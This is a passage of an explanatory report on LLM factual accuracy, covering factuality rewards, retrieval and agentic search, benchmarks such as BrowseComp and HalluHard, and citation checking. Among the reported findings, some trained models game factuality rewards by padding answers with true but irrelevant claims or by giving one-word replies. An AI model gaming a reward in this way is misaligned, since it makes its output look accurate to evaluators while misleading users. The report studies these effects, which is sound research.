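| Accuracy and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy and detail without the judge gave the highest share of supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred those answers least often. Chen and colleagues chose the model trained with the accuracy and judge rewards as their main model. This training halved the number of unsupported claims, but still left about 11 per answer.

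*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a binary reward for comparison, which gives credit only if the checker finds no errors in the whole answer. Padding doesn't increase this reward, but shorter answers are more likely to receive it. If 2% of claims are wrong, an answer with five claims would pass 90% of the time and one with 50 claims only 36%. The usual penalty for moving too far from the original model has to limit this incentive to write short answers.

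It is not yet clear how well these methods work outside the original experiments. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five of them, including Chen and colleagues'. Apart from two results on long answers, none of the methods significantly outperformed the model before retraining on any of four test sets. Two of the rewards had been designed for short questions. On long prompts, the model trained with one gave long, imprecise answers, and the model trained with the other gave one-word replies.

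The rerun used only a tenth as much training as Chen and colleagues did, so it does not fully refute their result. In the original test setup, the rerun raised accuracy on biographies from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims fell slightly. But 36% of the biographies contained true claims that were irrelevant to the prompt, so the judge had not prevented that shortcut.

Standard scoring hides the problem because it counts any supported claim, relevant or not. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, accuracy fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers. Changing the evidence source or the judging model also changed the scores more than any training method did.

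## Finding the right documents

Training a model to make fewer false claims doesn't give it facts that its weights lack. Document retrieval can supply them if the system finds a passage that contains the answer. Early retrieval systems searched once, before the model wrote anything. Current models can write their own queries and search many times for one question.

### The retrieval pipeline

To build the kind of index described earlier, a developer first chooses the length of its passages, perhaps a few hundred words. Short passages match a narrow question more precisely but leave out more context. Suppose a passage under the heading "Part-time staff" in a staff handbook begins "They get 12 days of leave". If the passage is stored without the heading, it doesn't show who "they" are. Some systems therefore attach the document's title and headings to every passage.

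An embedding model produces a vector $d$ for each passage and a vector $q$ for the query, and the system scores the passage by the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}.$$

A query about "time off for new parents" can match a passage about "parental leave" even though the two share no words. Embeddings are less reliable for exact strings such as part numbers and rare surnames, which keyword search handles well. The standard keyword formula is BM25:

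$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} w_t\, \frac{n_t\,(k+1)}{n_t + k\,(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{L})}.$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the passage, and $w_t$ is larger for rarer words. The setting $k$ limits the benefit of repeating a word. The setting $b$ controls how heavily the formula penalises a passage whose length $|d|$ exceeds the average $\bar{L}$.

Many systems run both searches and merge the two lists. A common method gives each passage $1/(60 + \text{rank})$ points for its place in each list. A passage that comes first in one list and twentieth in the other gets 0.0289 points, while one that comes third and fourth gets 0.0315 and ranks higher. A re-ranking model then processes the query together with each of the top candidates. This is more accurate than comparing vectors computed separately, but too slow for a whole collection. Finally, the system puts the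 best few passages into the prompt.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, measured how much the search method matters. They started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web, and kept 830 for which people had confirmed the evidence. They built a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents to search. With the whole question as the query, the top five results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents when the search used BM25 and 14.5% when it used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong embedding model.

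Part of this gap may come from how BM25 was set up. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) tested BM25 on the same benchmark, with the small open model gpt-oss-20b writing the queries. Indexing only the first 512 tokens of each document nearly doubled the share of correct answers, apparently because BM25 had handled differences in document length badly.

### Self-RAG and the decision to search

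Retrieving documents for every question can make answers worse. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding retrieved passages raised ChatGPT's accuracy on obscure PopQA questions from 29.3% to 50.8%, but lowered it from 74.3% to 65.7% on TriviaQA and from 70.1% to 54.7% on a set of health claims.

Self-RAG trains a model to decide for itself when it needs documents. The model learns to produce special markers along with its ordinary text, and it writes an answer one sentence at a time:

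1. It predicts whether documents would help with the next sentence. The system searches if the probability of "yes", as a share of the probabilities of all the possible retrieval markers, exceeds a chosen threshold.
2. If the system searches, the model writes a separate candidate sentence for each passage.
3. The model judges whether each passage is relevant, whether it supports the candidate sentence, and how useful the sentence is.
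4. The system ranks the candidates by

$$f = p(\text{sentence}) + 1.0\,s_{\text{relevant}} + 1.0\,s_{\text{supported}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{useful}},$$

where each $s$ is the normalised probability of the best verdict. A developer can change the weights without retraining the model, for example to favour well-supported sentences over fluent ones.

Asai and colleagues created the training data by having GPT-4 label some examples and training a smaller model to imitate its labels. The smaller model then inserted markers into 150,000 examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these examples scored 54.9% on PopQA. The same base model scored 48.7% when it was trained on the examples without markers and always given retrieved passages. Raising the search threshold, so that the model searched less, lowered accuracy more on PopQA than on the health claims.

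Self-RAG can reject a bad passage, but it does not learn to write a better query. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Corrective RAG, which grades the retrieved documents and falls back on web search if none of them is clearly good.

### Agentic search

In agentic search, the model decides whether to search, writes a query, reads the results, and then either answers or searches again. For the earlier question about *Citizen Mavzik*, an agent could identify the director with one search and look up his nationality with a second. A system that searches only once depends on one passage containing both facts.

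New queries find evidence that a longer list of results would miss. In BrowseComp-Plus, the top 100 results for the full question contained 47.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question, with five results each, and found 79.0% of the evidence in at most about 110 documents. Replacing BM25 with the embedding model raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and slightly reduced the number of searches.

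OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* (2026) shows how the number of search turns affects a newer model's accuracy. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, kept the model and search engine fixed. Claude Opus 5 answered 35.8% of the questions correctly with one turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25. In another set-up, the system searched for the question once before the model started, as in the basic pipeline, and accuracy was 11% to 12%. That run used a lower thinking setting, so the search method may not explain the whole difference.

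Developers train search agents by reinforcement learning, which is expensive because a single attempt at a question can take hundreds of searches. Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, replaced the live web with stored collections of pages that an agent was likely to look for. This cut the search fees for training from $4,548 to $17.52, and the agents did at least as well on the live web as agents trained on it. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) lets agents search a collection of files directly with command-line tools, without an index.

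### Separating search errors from reading errors

Suppose a system finds the evidence for a share $r$ of questions and reads it correctly with probability $u$. When it finds nothing, the model answers from memory and is right with probability $m$. Its accuracy is then

$$A = ru + (1-r)m.$$

With $r = 80\%$, $u = 90\%$ and $m = 40\%$, accuracy is $0.72 + 0.08 = 80\%$. Of the missing 20 points, 8 come from misreading ($0.8 \times 0.1$) and 12 from questions where the system found no evidence and memory failed too ($0.2 \times 0.6$). The table shows how changing one part affects accuracy.

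| Change | Accuracy | Lost to misreading | Lost to missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 8 points | 12 points |
| Evidence found 90% of the time | 85% | 9 points | 6 points |
| Evidence read correctly 95% of the time | 84% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Memory right 70% of the time | 86% | 8 points | 6 points |
| Bad results mislead the model, so memory is right only 20% of the time | 76% | 8 points | 16 points |

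Each of the three improvements halves one kind of failure, and their benefits are similar. Once search improves, misreading becomes the larger problem. The last row gives the result without the assumption that a failed search does no harm.

The formula also shows when searching is worthwhile. Compared with answering from memory, search changes accuracy by

$$A - m = r(u - m),$$

so it helps only if the model reads documents more reliably than it remembers. A model that remembers 95% of the answers would drop to 91% if it searched every time at the rates above. This may be part of the reason why retrieval hurt ChatGPT on TriviaQA, where its memory was good, and helped on PopQA, where it was poor.

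BrowseComp-Plus makes it possible to estimate these quantities for a real system. GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of the questions when it searched with the embedding model and 93.5% when it received all the evidence. If it could answer none of them from memory, it must have found enough evidence for about 38% of them. By this estimate, search failures caused about 62 of the 65 percentage points it missed, and misreading caused fewer than three. Misreading probably caused more than this, because GPT-4.1 read the supplied evidence without the distracting documents that a search also returns.

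Qwen3-32B, an open model, shows the same contrast. It answered 83.3% of the questions when given the evidence but only 10.4% when it had to search. It averaged less than one search per question, despite being prompted to use the search tool.

### Searching too little and too much

A model that searches only when its confidence is low will miss outdated facts, because its confidence in them can be high. A model trained before July 2024, for example, would probably still name Rishi Sunak as Britain's prime minister with high confidence. For facts that change, words such as "current" or "latest" in the question may be a better trigger for searching than low confidence.

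Outdated knowledge can also lead a model to write bad search queries. In *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, a developer's small test of OpenAI's search tool, the model added a year from its training period to queries it wrote in 2026. A search engine might then return old pages, which would seem to confirm the model's outdated information.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as how many eggs tigers lay. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

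Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' rates fell by about 2.5 points on average. The evidence for a general effect is therefore weaker than it appears from the overall figures, although seven of those eight abstained less when they could search.

The retrieved documents may make models more likely to answer. People rarely write pages saying that something is unknown, and only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. The six models in this analysis abstained about 90% of the time or more when all the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer, but less than 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support one.

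Adding a few examples of good abstention to the prompt raised the abstention rate from 50.2% to 63.4% across six models, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about two points. Adding ten artificial documents per question that pointed out the problem with the question raised abstention by only 3.6 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that these documents ranked too low in the results or that too many ordinary ones surrounded them.

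Training can make over-searching worse. *SAAS* (2026) reports that an agent rewarded only for correct final answers soon began searching by default. By the end of training, its measured rate of redundant further searching was close to 50%. A fixed penalty per search did not solve the problem, because the point at which a model needs to search shifts during training.

### Queries and sources that miss the answer

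A model needs some background knowledge to write a good query. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model may search for the wrong thing if it misinterprets an acronym, but they give only one example. Results from the FACTS suite suggest that the problem is limited, since GPT-5 mini did well on search despite having little stored knowledge. However, those questions may have supplied most of the names the model needed. A user who mentions only an unfamiliar abbreviation gives the model less information for its query.

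Language is another obstacle. *CocoonBench* (2026) tests agents on questions whose evidence is spread across pages in different languages. Telling agents which language to start in raised their accuracy slightly, but it also made them more likely to go wrong by following leads in the wrong language. This happened in 34.3% of cases, compared with 16.7% and 14.4% under two other prompts. The hint can apparently keep an agent searching in one language when the rest of the evidence is in another.

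The answer may also lie outside the part of a document that the model sees. In BrowseComp-Plus, agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each search result. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the documents labelled as containing the answer had it in those tokens. A tool for opening full documents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%, but Qwen3-32B's by only about one point, because that model seldom used it.

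Some evidence cannot be retrieved, whatever the query. When Chen and colleagues built their collection, OpenAI's o3 supplied web sources for 1,142 questions. The researchers dropped 137 of these questions, or 12%, because they could not download at least one page. Some of the addresses o3 gave were hallucinated, and the researchers' software failed on other pages. Another 175 questions failed the human checks, most often because the annotators could not find enough evidence. Similarly, even a better search engine cannot retrieve evidence from subscription databases or unpublished records without access to them.

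### Why search benchmarks have to keep getting harder

Search has made short factual questions easy for language models. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) reported that, with search, GPT-4o scored 90% on SimpleQA and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 88%. The two-point gap suggests that a model's own knowledge matters little once it can look things up. GPT-5 with search later reached about 95%, leaving little room on the benchmark to measure further improvement.

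*SealQA* (2025) used harder questions, chosen because web searches for them tend to return conflicting or unhelpful results. On its Seal-Hard set, search raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 11.8% to 15.0% and lowered GPT-4.1 mini's from 13.8% to 11.8%.

BrowseComp questions give several clues to the answer. One published example describes a humorous fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, has a backstory involving selfless ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man. Each clue fits many characters, so an agent has to propose candidates and check them against the other clues. In a run that OpenRouter published, a model with one search step made two broad searches and gave no answer.

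Leading models now do well on this test too. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), a table of Anthropic's results in R&D World (2026), and Zeng (2026) in *MaxSail*.

| System | BrowseComp | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3% | R&D World |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | OpenAI |
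| Claude Mythos 5, one agent | 88.0% | R&D World |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | OpenAI |
| MaxSail, 35 billion parameters | 86.9% | Zeng |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the systems did not all use the same search tools. In OpenRouter's tests, changing only the search engine moved Claude Opus 5's score between 82.2% and 89.0%. The number of search turns allowed can also reverse a ranking. With the same engine, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by about ten points when each had one search turn, but lost by almost seven when each had 25.

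High scores may also partly reflect leaked answers. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs, and introduces a new set of questions to be answered from tens of millions of Wikipedia documents. MaxSail scored 87% on BrowseComp but only 48.3% on LoHoSearch, a test that Zeng kept out of MaxSail's development. The gap shows that a high BrowseComp score doesn't guarantee similar results on other difficult searches. It doesn't prove that leaks or tuning inflated the BrowseComp score, because LoHoSearch may be harder.

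Neither kind of test closely resembles everyday use. *Search Arena* (2025) collected about 24,000 conversations with search-equipped models and compared samples of users' prompts with benchmark questions. About 80% of the BrowseComp questions were framed as puzzles, compared with 3% of the users' prompts. In the comparison with SimpleQA, 97% of the benchmark's questions asked for an exact detail such as a name or date, compared with 41% of the users' prompts. More than a quarter of the prompts asked for an explanation, an analysis or step-by-step guidance, for which a system usually needs several documents.

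## Using the documents that were found

After a system puts documents into the prompt, the model still has to work out what they establish. A passage may cover the right subject but lack the answer, or the answer may be hidden among pages of irrelevant text. A document may also be false, or contradict what the model learned in training.

### Related documents without the answer

In the *Citizen Mavzik* example, the retrieved biography named the film's director but not his nationality. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) offers a test for such cases. Context is sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer to the question. The test doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a system can apply it to questions whose answers nobody has checked. This also means a false document can be sufficient. For example, a page with the wrong date for a battle still contains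 enough information to answer when the battle took place.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer each question. Its labels matched human ones in about 93% of 115 examples. A language model then sorted the responses into correct answers, abstentions and "hallucinations", which here means any wrong answer.

When the context was sufficient, the leading models of 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually answered correctly. When it was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models made many mistakes even with sufficient context. Gemma, one of the smaller models, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Related text evidently made it much more likely to answer, even when that text lacked the necessary facts.

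Even when the context was insufficient, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. A model may have learned the missing fact in training, or may guess correctly between "yes" and "no". A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would therefore lose many right answers.

### Irrelevant text and overlooked text

Even when the answer is in the prompt, other text there can distract the model. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, and the models of the time solved far fewer of them.

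In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) found that passages that were related to the question but didn't contain the answer lowered accuracy, while random documents did little harm and sometimes helped. This is a problem for retrieval systems because they rank passages by how closely they resemble the question, so the wrong passages they return are likely to be the kind that lowers accuracy.

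Accuracy can also depend on where the answer appears. *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) varied the position of one document containing the answer among others that lacked it. Models did best when that document came near the beginning or the end. With 20 or 30 documents and the answer in the middle, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than with no documents.

Newer models may not share this weakness. In 2026, the industry-analysis site AIMultiple ran a long-document test with 204 questions based on financial articles published after the models' training cutoffs. The questions asked for figures that were not in the text, so the correct response was to say that the figures were missing. AIMultiple found no correlation between position and hallucination.

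Individual models varied more than that summary suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 82.4% of the questions right in the middle position and 63.2% at the end, while Claude Opus 4.8 got 76.5% right in the middle and 85.3% at the end. The percentages fit 68 questions per position, so Opus's difference is only six questions. Claude Fable 5 got everything right, but it ran as an agent and may have had tools that the other models lacked.

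This test measures whether a model invents a missing figure, so a model could do well on it and still overlook a clause in the middle of a contract. *Lost in the Middle* measured whether a model finds an answer that is present.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Early research on knowledge conflicts found that models relied too much on memory. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model answered correctly and replaced the answer in the accompanying passage with another name of the same kind. If $p_o$ is the share of replies that still give the original answer and $p_s$ the share that give the substitute, reliance on memory is

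$$M = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

A model that always followed the passage would score 0. The tested models often repeated the original answer, and larger models did so more often.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They first asked a model for its answer and its reasons, then had a language model write a coherent passage supporting a different answer. Models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually gave up their original answer when shown only that passage. They tended to favour the passage that agreed with their memory if they were shown one of each kind.

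The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Swapping one name leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. If a 2025 article about Britain's prime minister names someone else but still mentions a career as director of public prosecutions, a reader who knows Keir Starmer's biography has good reason to doubt the name. Xie, Zhang and colleagues also tried passages with swapped names, and their models resisted these much more than the coherent ones. Longpre and colleagues also used different models, fairly small ones that they had trained specifically to answer questions.

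Later work suggests that models sometimes follow the document and sometimes their stored knowledge. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) changed details in documents, such as drug doses and Olympic records, some slightly and some absurdly. Six leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one from the document. They did so less when the false value was far-fetched or when they were confident in their own answer.

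Whether a model should follow a document that contradicts its memory depends on why the two disagree. A model trained before July 2024 should accept from a 2025 article that Starmer is prime minister, but a model that has learned the correct dose of a drug should not automatically accept the dose in a leaflet with a misplaced decimal point. Suppose that, in 100 conflicts, the document is right 70 times, the model's memory 20 times and neither 10 times. A model that always follows the document gets 70 right. To get 90 right, it would have to identify the 20 cases in which its memory is right, which requires evidence about the documents' dates, origins and agreement with other sources.

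A high score for following documents is therefore more reassuring to someone who wants a contract summarised than to someone asking about the news.

### False and changing news

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots on questions whose sources change or are wrong. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They then examined by hand the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They assessed accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

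Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But models sometimes presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Some also treated a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. A page about the rules in England can be correct and up to date without answering a question from someone in Scotland, so one would expect this error from a model that treats insufficient context as sufficient.

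A few answers changed in substance over the ten weeks, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Asking a chatbot once therefore gives limited evidence of how it will answer the next day.

False stories are a harder case, because the first pages about a fake image may be the posts that spread it. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, before and after its journalists had written about them. The subjects included AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels. Before an article appears, a model may have little to go on except the false posts, and should answer that it can't confirm the story. If it still gives misinformation after a correction is published, it has either not found the correction or not given it enough weight, and the answer alone does not show which.

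### HalluHard and citations that do not support the claim

Citations should make such errors easier to catch, since a reader can open the source. Fan and colleagues tested how often this works with HalluHard, a set of 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from papers published by 2023, half of them with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. The medical questions use guidelines that were public before 2023. Most models therefore probably had a chance to see the material in training.

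Each conversation has three turns. The model answers an opening question, then two follow-up questions from a second model, which plays the user and reads the conversation before asking them. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources within the text.

In the legal, research and medical fields, a judge checks up to five claims from each answer:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation. It skips statements without one.
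2. The judge searches for the cited work, in up to five rounds, and downloads web pages and PDF files.
3. It selects the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the cited work exists as described, and whether the work supports the claim. If it can't decide, another model with web search takes over.

A claim fails if either its citation or its content is wrong. One claim correctly cited Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA paper but failed on content because it described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when they are supposed to have answers that do not change.

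In the comparison described earlier, the judge agreed with human annotators about content 87.9% of the time. It agreed with them about references 97.0% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 93.5% of the time. All the claims in the sample came from the research field, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine is less certain.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for invented software packages and functions and fails the whole answer if it finds one. The averages below therefore combine the share of hallucinated claims in three fields with the share of failed answers in programming. Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the other three fields to limit costs. All figures are hallucination rates in per cent.

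| Model | Average | Research | Medical | Legal | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 46.0 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 53.8 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 38.2 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 |

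Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average rate. But with search, Claude's rate on coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's rate on law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. These figures are based on about 600 answers and 1,500 claims, so both increases are small enough to be due to chance. Still, neither result shows the improvement that search brought in research and medicine.

HalluHard is a demanding test of grounding, so these rates do not mean that 84% of what Claude wrote about research was false. The judge is instructed to fail a claim with several parts even if the source supports all but one of them, and to fail a reference if any detail, such as the year, is wrong. A true statement with the wrong citation therefore counts as a hallucination. The judge is also given only excerpts from a long paper, so it may miss the supporting sentence.

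Separating the two kinds of failure shows what search fixes. The last column, calculated here from the published rates, covers only claims that correctly cited a real work and gives the share that the source did not fully support.

| Research questions | Missing or wrong work | Unsupported content | Unsupported, where the work was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
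| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |

With search, both models nearly always cited real works, but about a quarter of Claude's correctly cited claims, and half of GPT-5.2's, went beyond what the work supported. A reader who only checks that a cited paper exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

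Part of the reason is that search found the papers but did not give the models their full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. The models may have filled in details from an abstract or from memory. Claude's lower rate may partly reflect easier sources rather than more careful reading, since it cited encyclopaedic pages more often while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers.

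In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references (20%), but Claude Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of 256 (4%), so repeated references can explain only part of the increase. The follow-up questions may also have asked for finer details that the models knew less well.

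In coding conversations, by contrast, later turns had fewer errors, so a longer conversation is not always riskier. These conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to one function or bug, which left the model less room to invent things.

More thinking had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without thinking to 28.8% at the low setting, rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting tested. Models that thought longer also cited more works and made more claims, so they had more chances to make errors.

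All these models date from 2025, so their rates are weak evidence of how current models perform. Any system that gives citations is still worth testing for cases where it cites a real paper but reports it incorrectly.

### Training on noisy documents

Developers can teach a model to cope with bad search results by including such results in its training. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions paired with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. As few as 1,000 examples made it robust to irrelevant passages while keeping most of the benefit of good ones. They also tried filtering out passages that did not support the answer, which prevented harm but also removed useful passages.

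Longpre and colleagues did something similar for knowledge conflicts, adding passages with swapped names to the training data. Their models relied less on memory and did 4% to 7% better on kinds of questions not in the training data. However, because the method teaches a model to follow the passage, it would make the model easier to mislead with a false one.

### Quoting before answering

Asking a model to find the relevant sentence before it answers can greatly improve its accuracy. *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a test in which a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco was inserted into a long collection of unrelated essays. The model often declined to answer a question about that sentence. When Anthropic started the model's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", its score rose from 27% to 98%.

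The model had apparently tended not to use a single sentence that didn't belong with the rest, so this figure is a poor guide to the benefit on ordinary documents. It also comes from a three-year-old model.

*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to quote from the documents it was given. The training questions came with one useful document and several distracting ones, and the example answers quoted the useful document while reasoning towards the result. Compared with a model trained on the same documents with short answers, it scored almost 10 points higher on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and about 15 points higher on questions about Hugging Face's programming tools. It did no better on another set of programming questions. The experiment added quotations and reasoning together, so the reasoning may have helped as much as the quotations.

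A quotation is also easy to verify, because software can search the document for the exact words. That check catches an invented quotation but not a real one that fails to support the conclusion. For instance, a sentence about Gerard III's marriage to Margaretha of Brabant, quoted accurately from the article on him, would pass the check but wouldn't support an answer about Gerard I.

### Checking each citation

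A second model can compare each claim with its source before the user sees the answer. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one whose citations best supported its statements. On one set of questions, the share of statements fully supported by their citations rose from about 74% to 85%, while the accuracy of the answers hardly changed. The same automatic checker chose and graded the answers, so the real improvement was probably smaller.

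HalluHard's judge gives a rough idea of what a better checker could do. Suppose it correctly classifies 88% of supported claims and 88% of unsupported ones, and a system deletes every claim it rejects. Claude Opus 4.5 with search makes about 30 unsupported claims in every 100 on research questions. The system would delete about 26 of these, along with 8 or 9 supported claims. About 4 unsupported claims would be left, or around 5% of the remaining claims.

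Marking doubtful claims for the reader would avoid that loss, as would returning them to the model with the relevant page for correction. Either way, the checker needs the full text, because a checker given only the abstract lacks the same information as the model that wrote the claim.

### Abstaining when the evidence is insufficient

Joren and colleagues use their sufficiency label to decide when a system should withhold an answer. Because models are often right despite insufficient context, they combine the label with the model's own confidence estimate. They fit a simple statistical model to past answers to predict errors from these two signals, and the system abstains when the predicted risk is above a chosen limit. Among the questions the system still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

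A plain instruction may help more when the answer has to come from the document. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* tested this in September 2026 with 42 pairs of web pages. The two pages in each pair differed by one row, so only one contained the requested detail, but both contained a decoy. For example, a page might show "Was $493.00" but no current price, or name a fact-checker but no author.

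Each model performed the task twice, once with an instruction to return null (no value) rather than guess when information was missing from the page, and once without that instruction. On pages that lacked the answer, the instruction cut the average share of made-up values across 16 models from 70.7% to 20.2%.

| Model | Made-up values without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
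| GPT-6 Luna | 25 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 35 of 36 | 19 of 36 |

Every model improved, so the overall effect is convincing even though each ran only once. The exact ranking is not convincing, because one or two pages would change it. Earn an Honest Dollar comes from a group that also runs a marketplace where software agents buy and sell such services, which gives the group a commercial interest in the subject. These figures cover only pages without the answer, so anyone adopting the instruction would also need to count how often a model returns null when the answer is there.

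The result suggests that many current models can distinguish a decoy from an answer but fill in empty fields unless instructed not to. Adding an instruction takes far fewer resources than retraining. The same wording could be too strict for facts outside the page, since it would also suppress correct answers the model learned in training.

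## Why specialised fields need separate treatment

The errors described so far, such as inventing a reference or misreading a date, can occur in any field. But a good score on general questions is weak evidence that a model is reliable in medicine, law or finance.

### What makes these fields harder

Professionals often need facts that few documents mention. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-5 on questions drawn from systematic reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. GPT-5 answered 67.8% correctly and did better on reviews that had been cited more often. The number of articles published in the research area made little difference (a correlation of −0.14), so a well-studied area can still contain facts that models rarely get right. Highly cited reviews may also reach clearer conclusions, which would make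 their questions easier.

The right answer can also depend on the place, the date or the person. HalluHard includes a legal question about whether a witness may testify that a mechanic spoke, the night before an alleged assault, of leaving to visit his mother in a distant city. The question doesn't name a country or state, although courts differ in their rules on second-hand testimony. In medicine, the missing detail is often about the patient. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor asking which laboratory tests to run every year after weight-loss surgery. Patients who have had a gastric bypass, which reduces the absorption of nutrients, generally need closer monitoring than those whose operation only restricted how much they can eat.

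A single authoritative source can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. When a medical body changes a guideline, the old advice remains on many web pages, and training data that includes all of them will contain it far more often than the new advice. In the editorial *Please stay seated*, the gastroenterologist Siau (2025) argues that experts should select the material for medical models. Siau adds that restricting a model to published research would not be enough, because the research literature also contains flawed studies and conflicting guidelines.

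A correct answer can mislead by leaving something out. Feng and colleagues show two answers to the question about surgery. One lists yearly tests for iron, vitamin B12, zinc and several other nutrients, but omits the vitamin A test that the other recommends, especially after a bypass. Even if every test on the first list is appropriate, a checker that verifies only the claims present would miss the omission. The researchers therefore had doctors rate completeness separately from accuracy.

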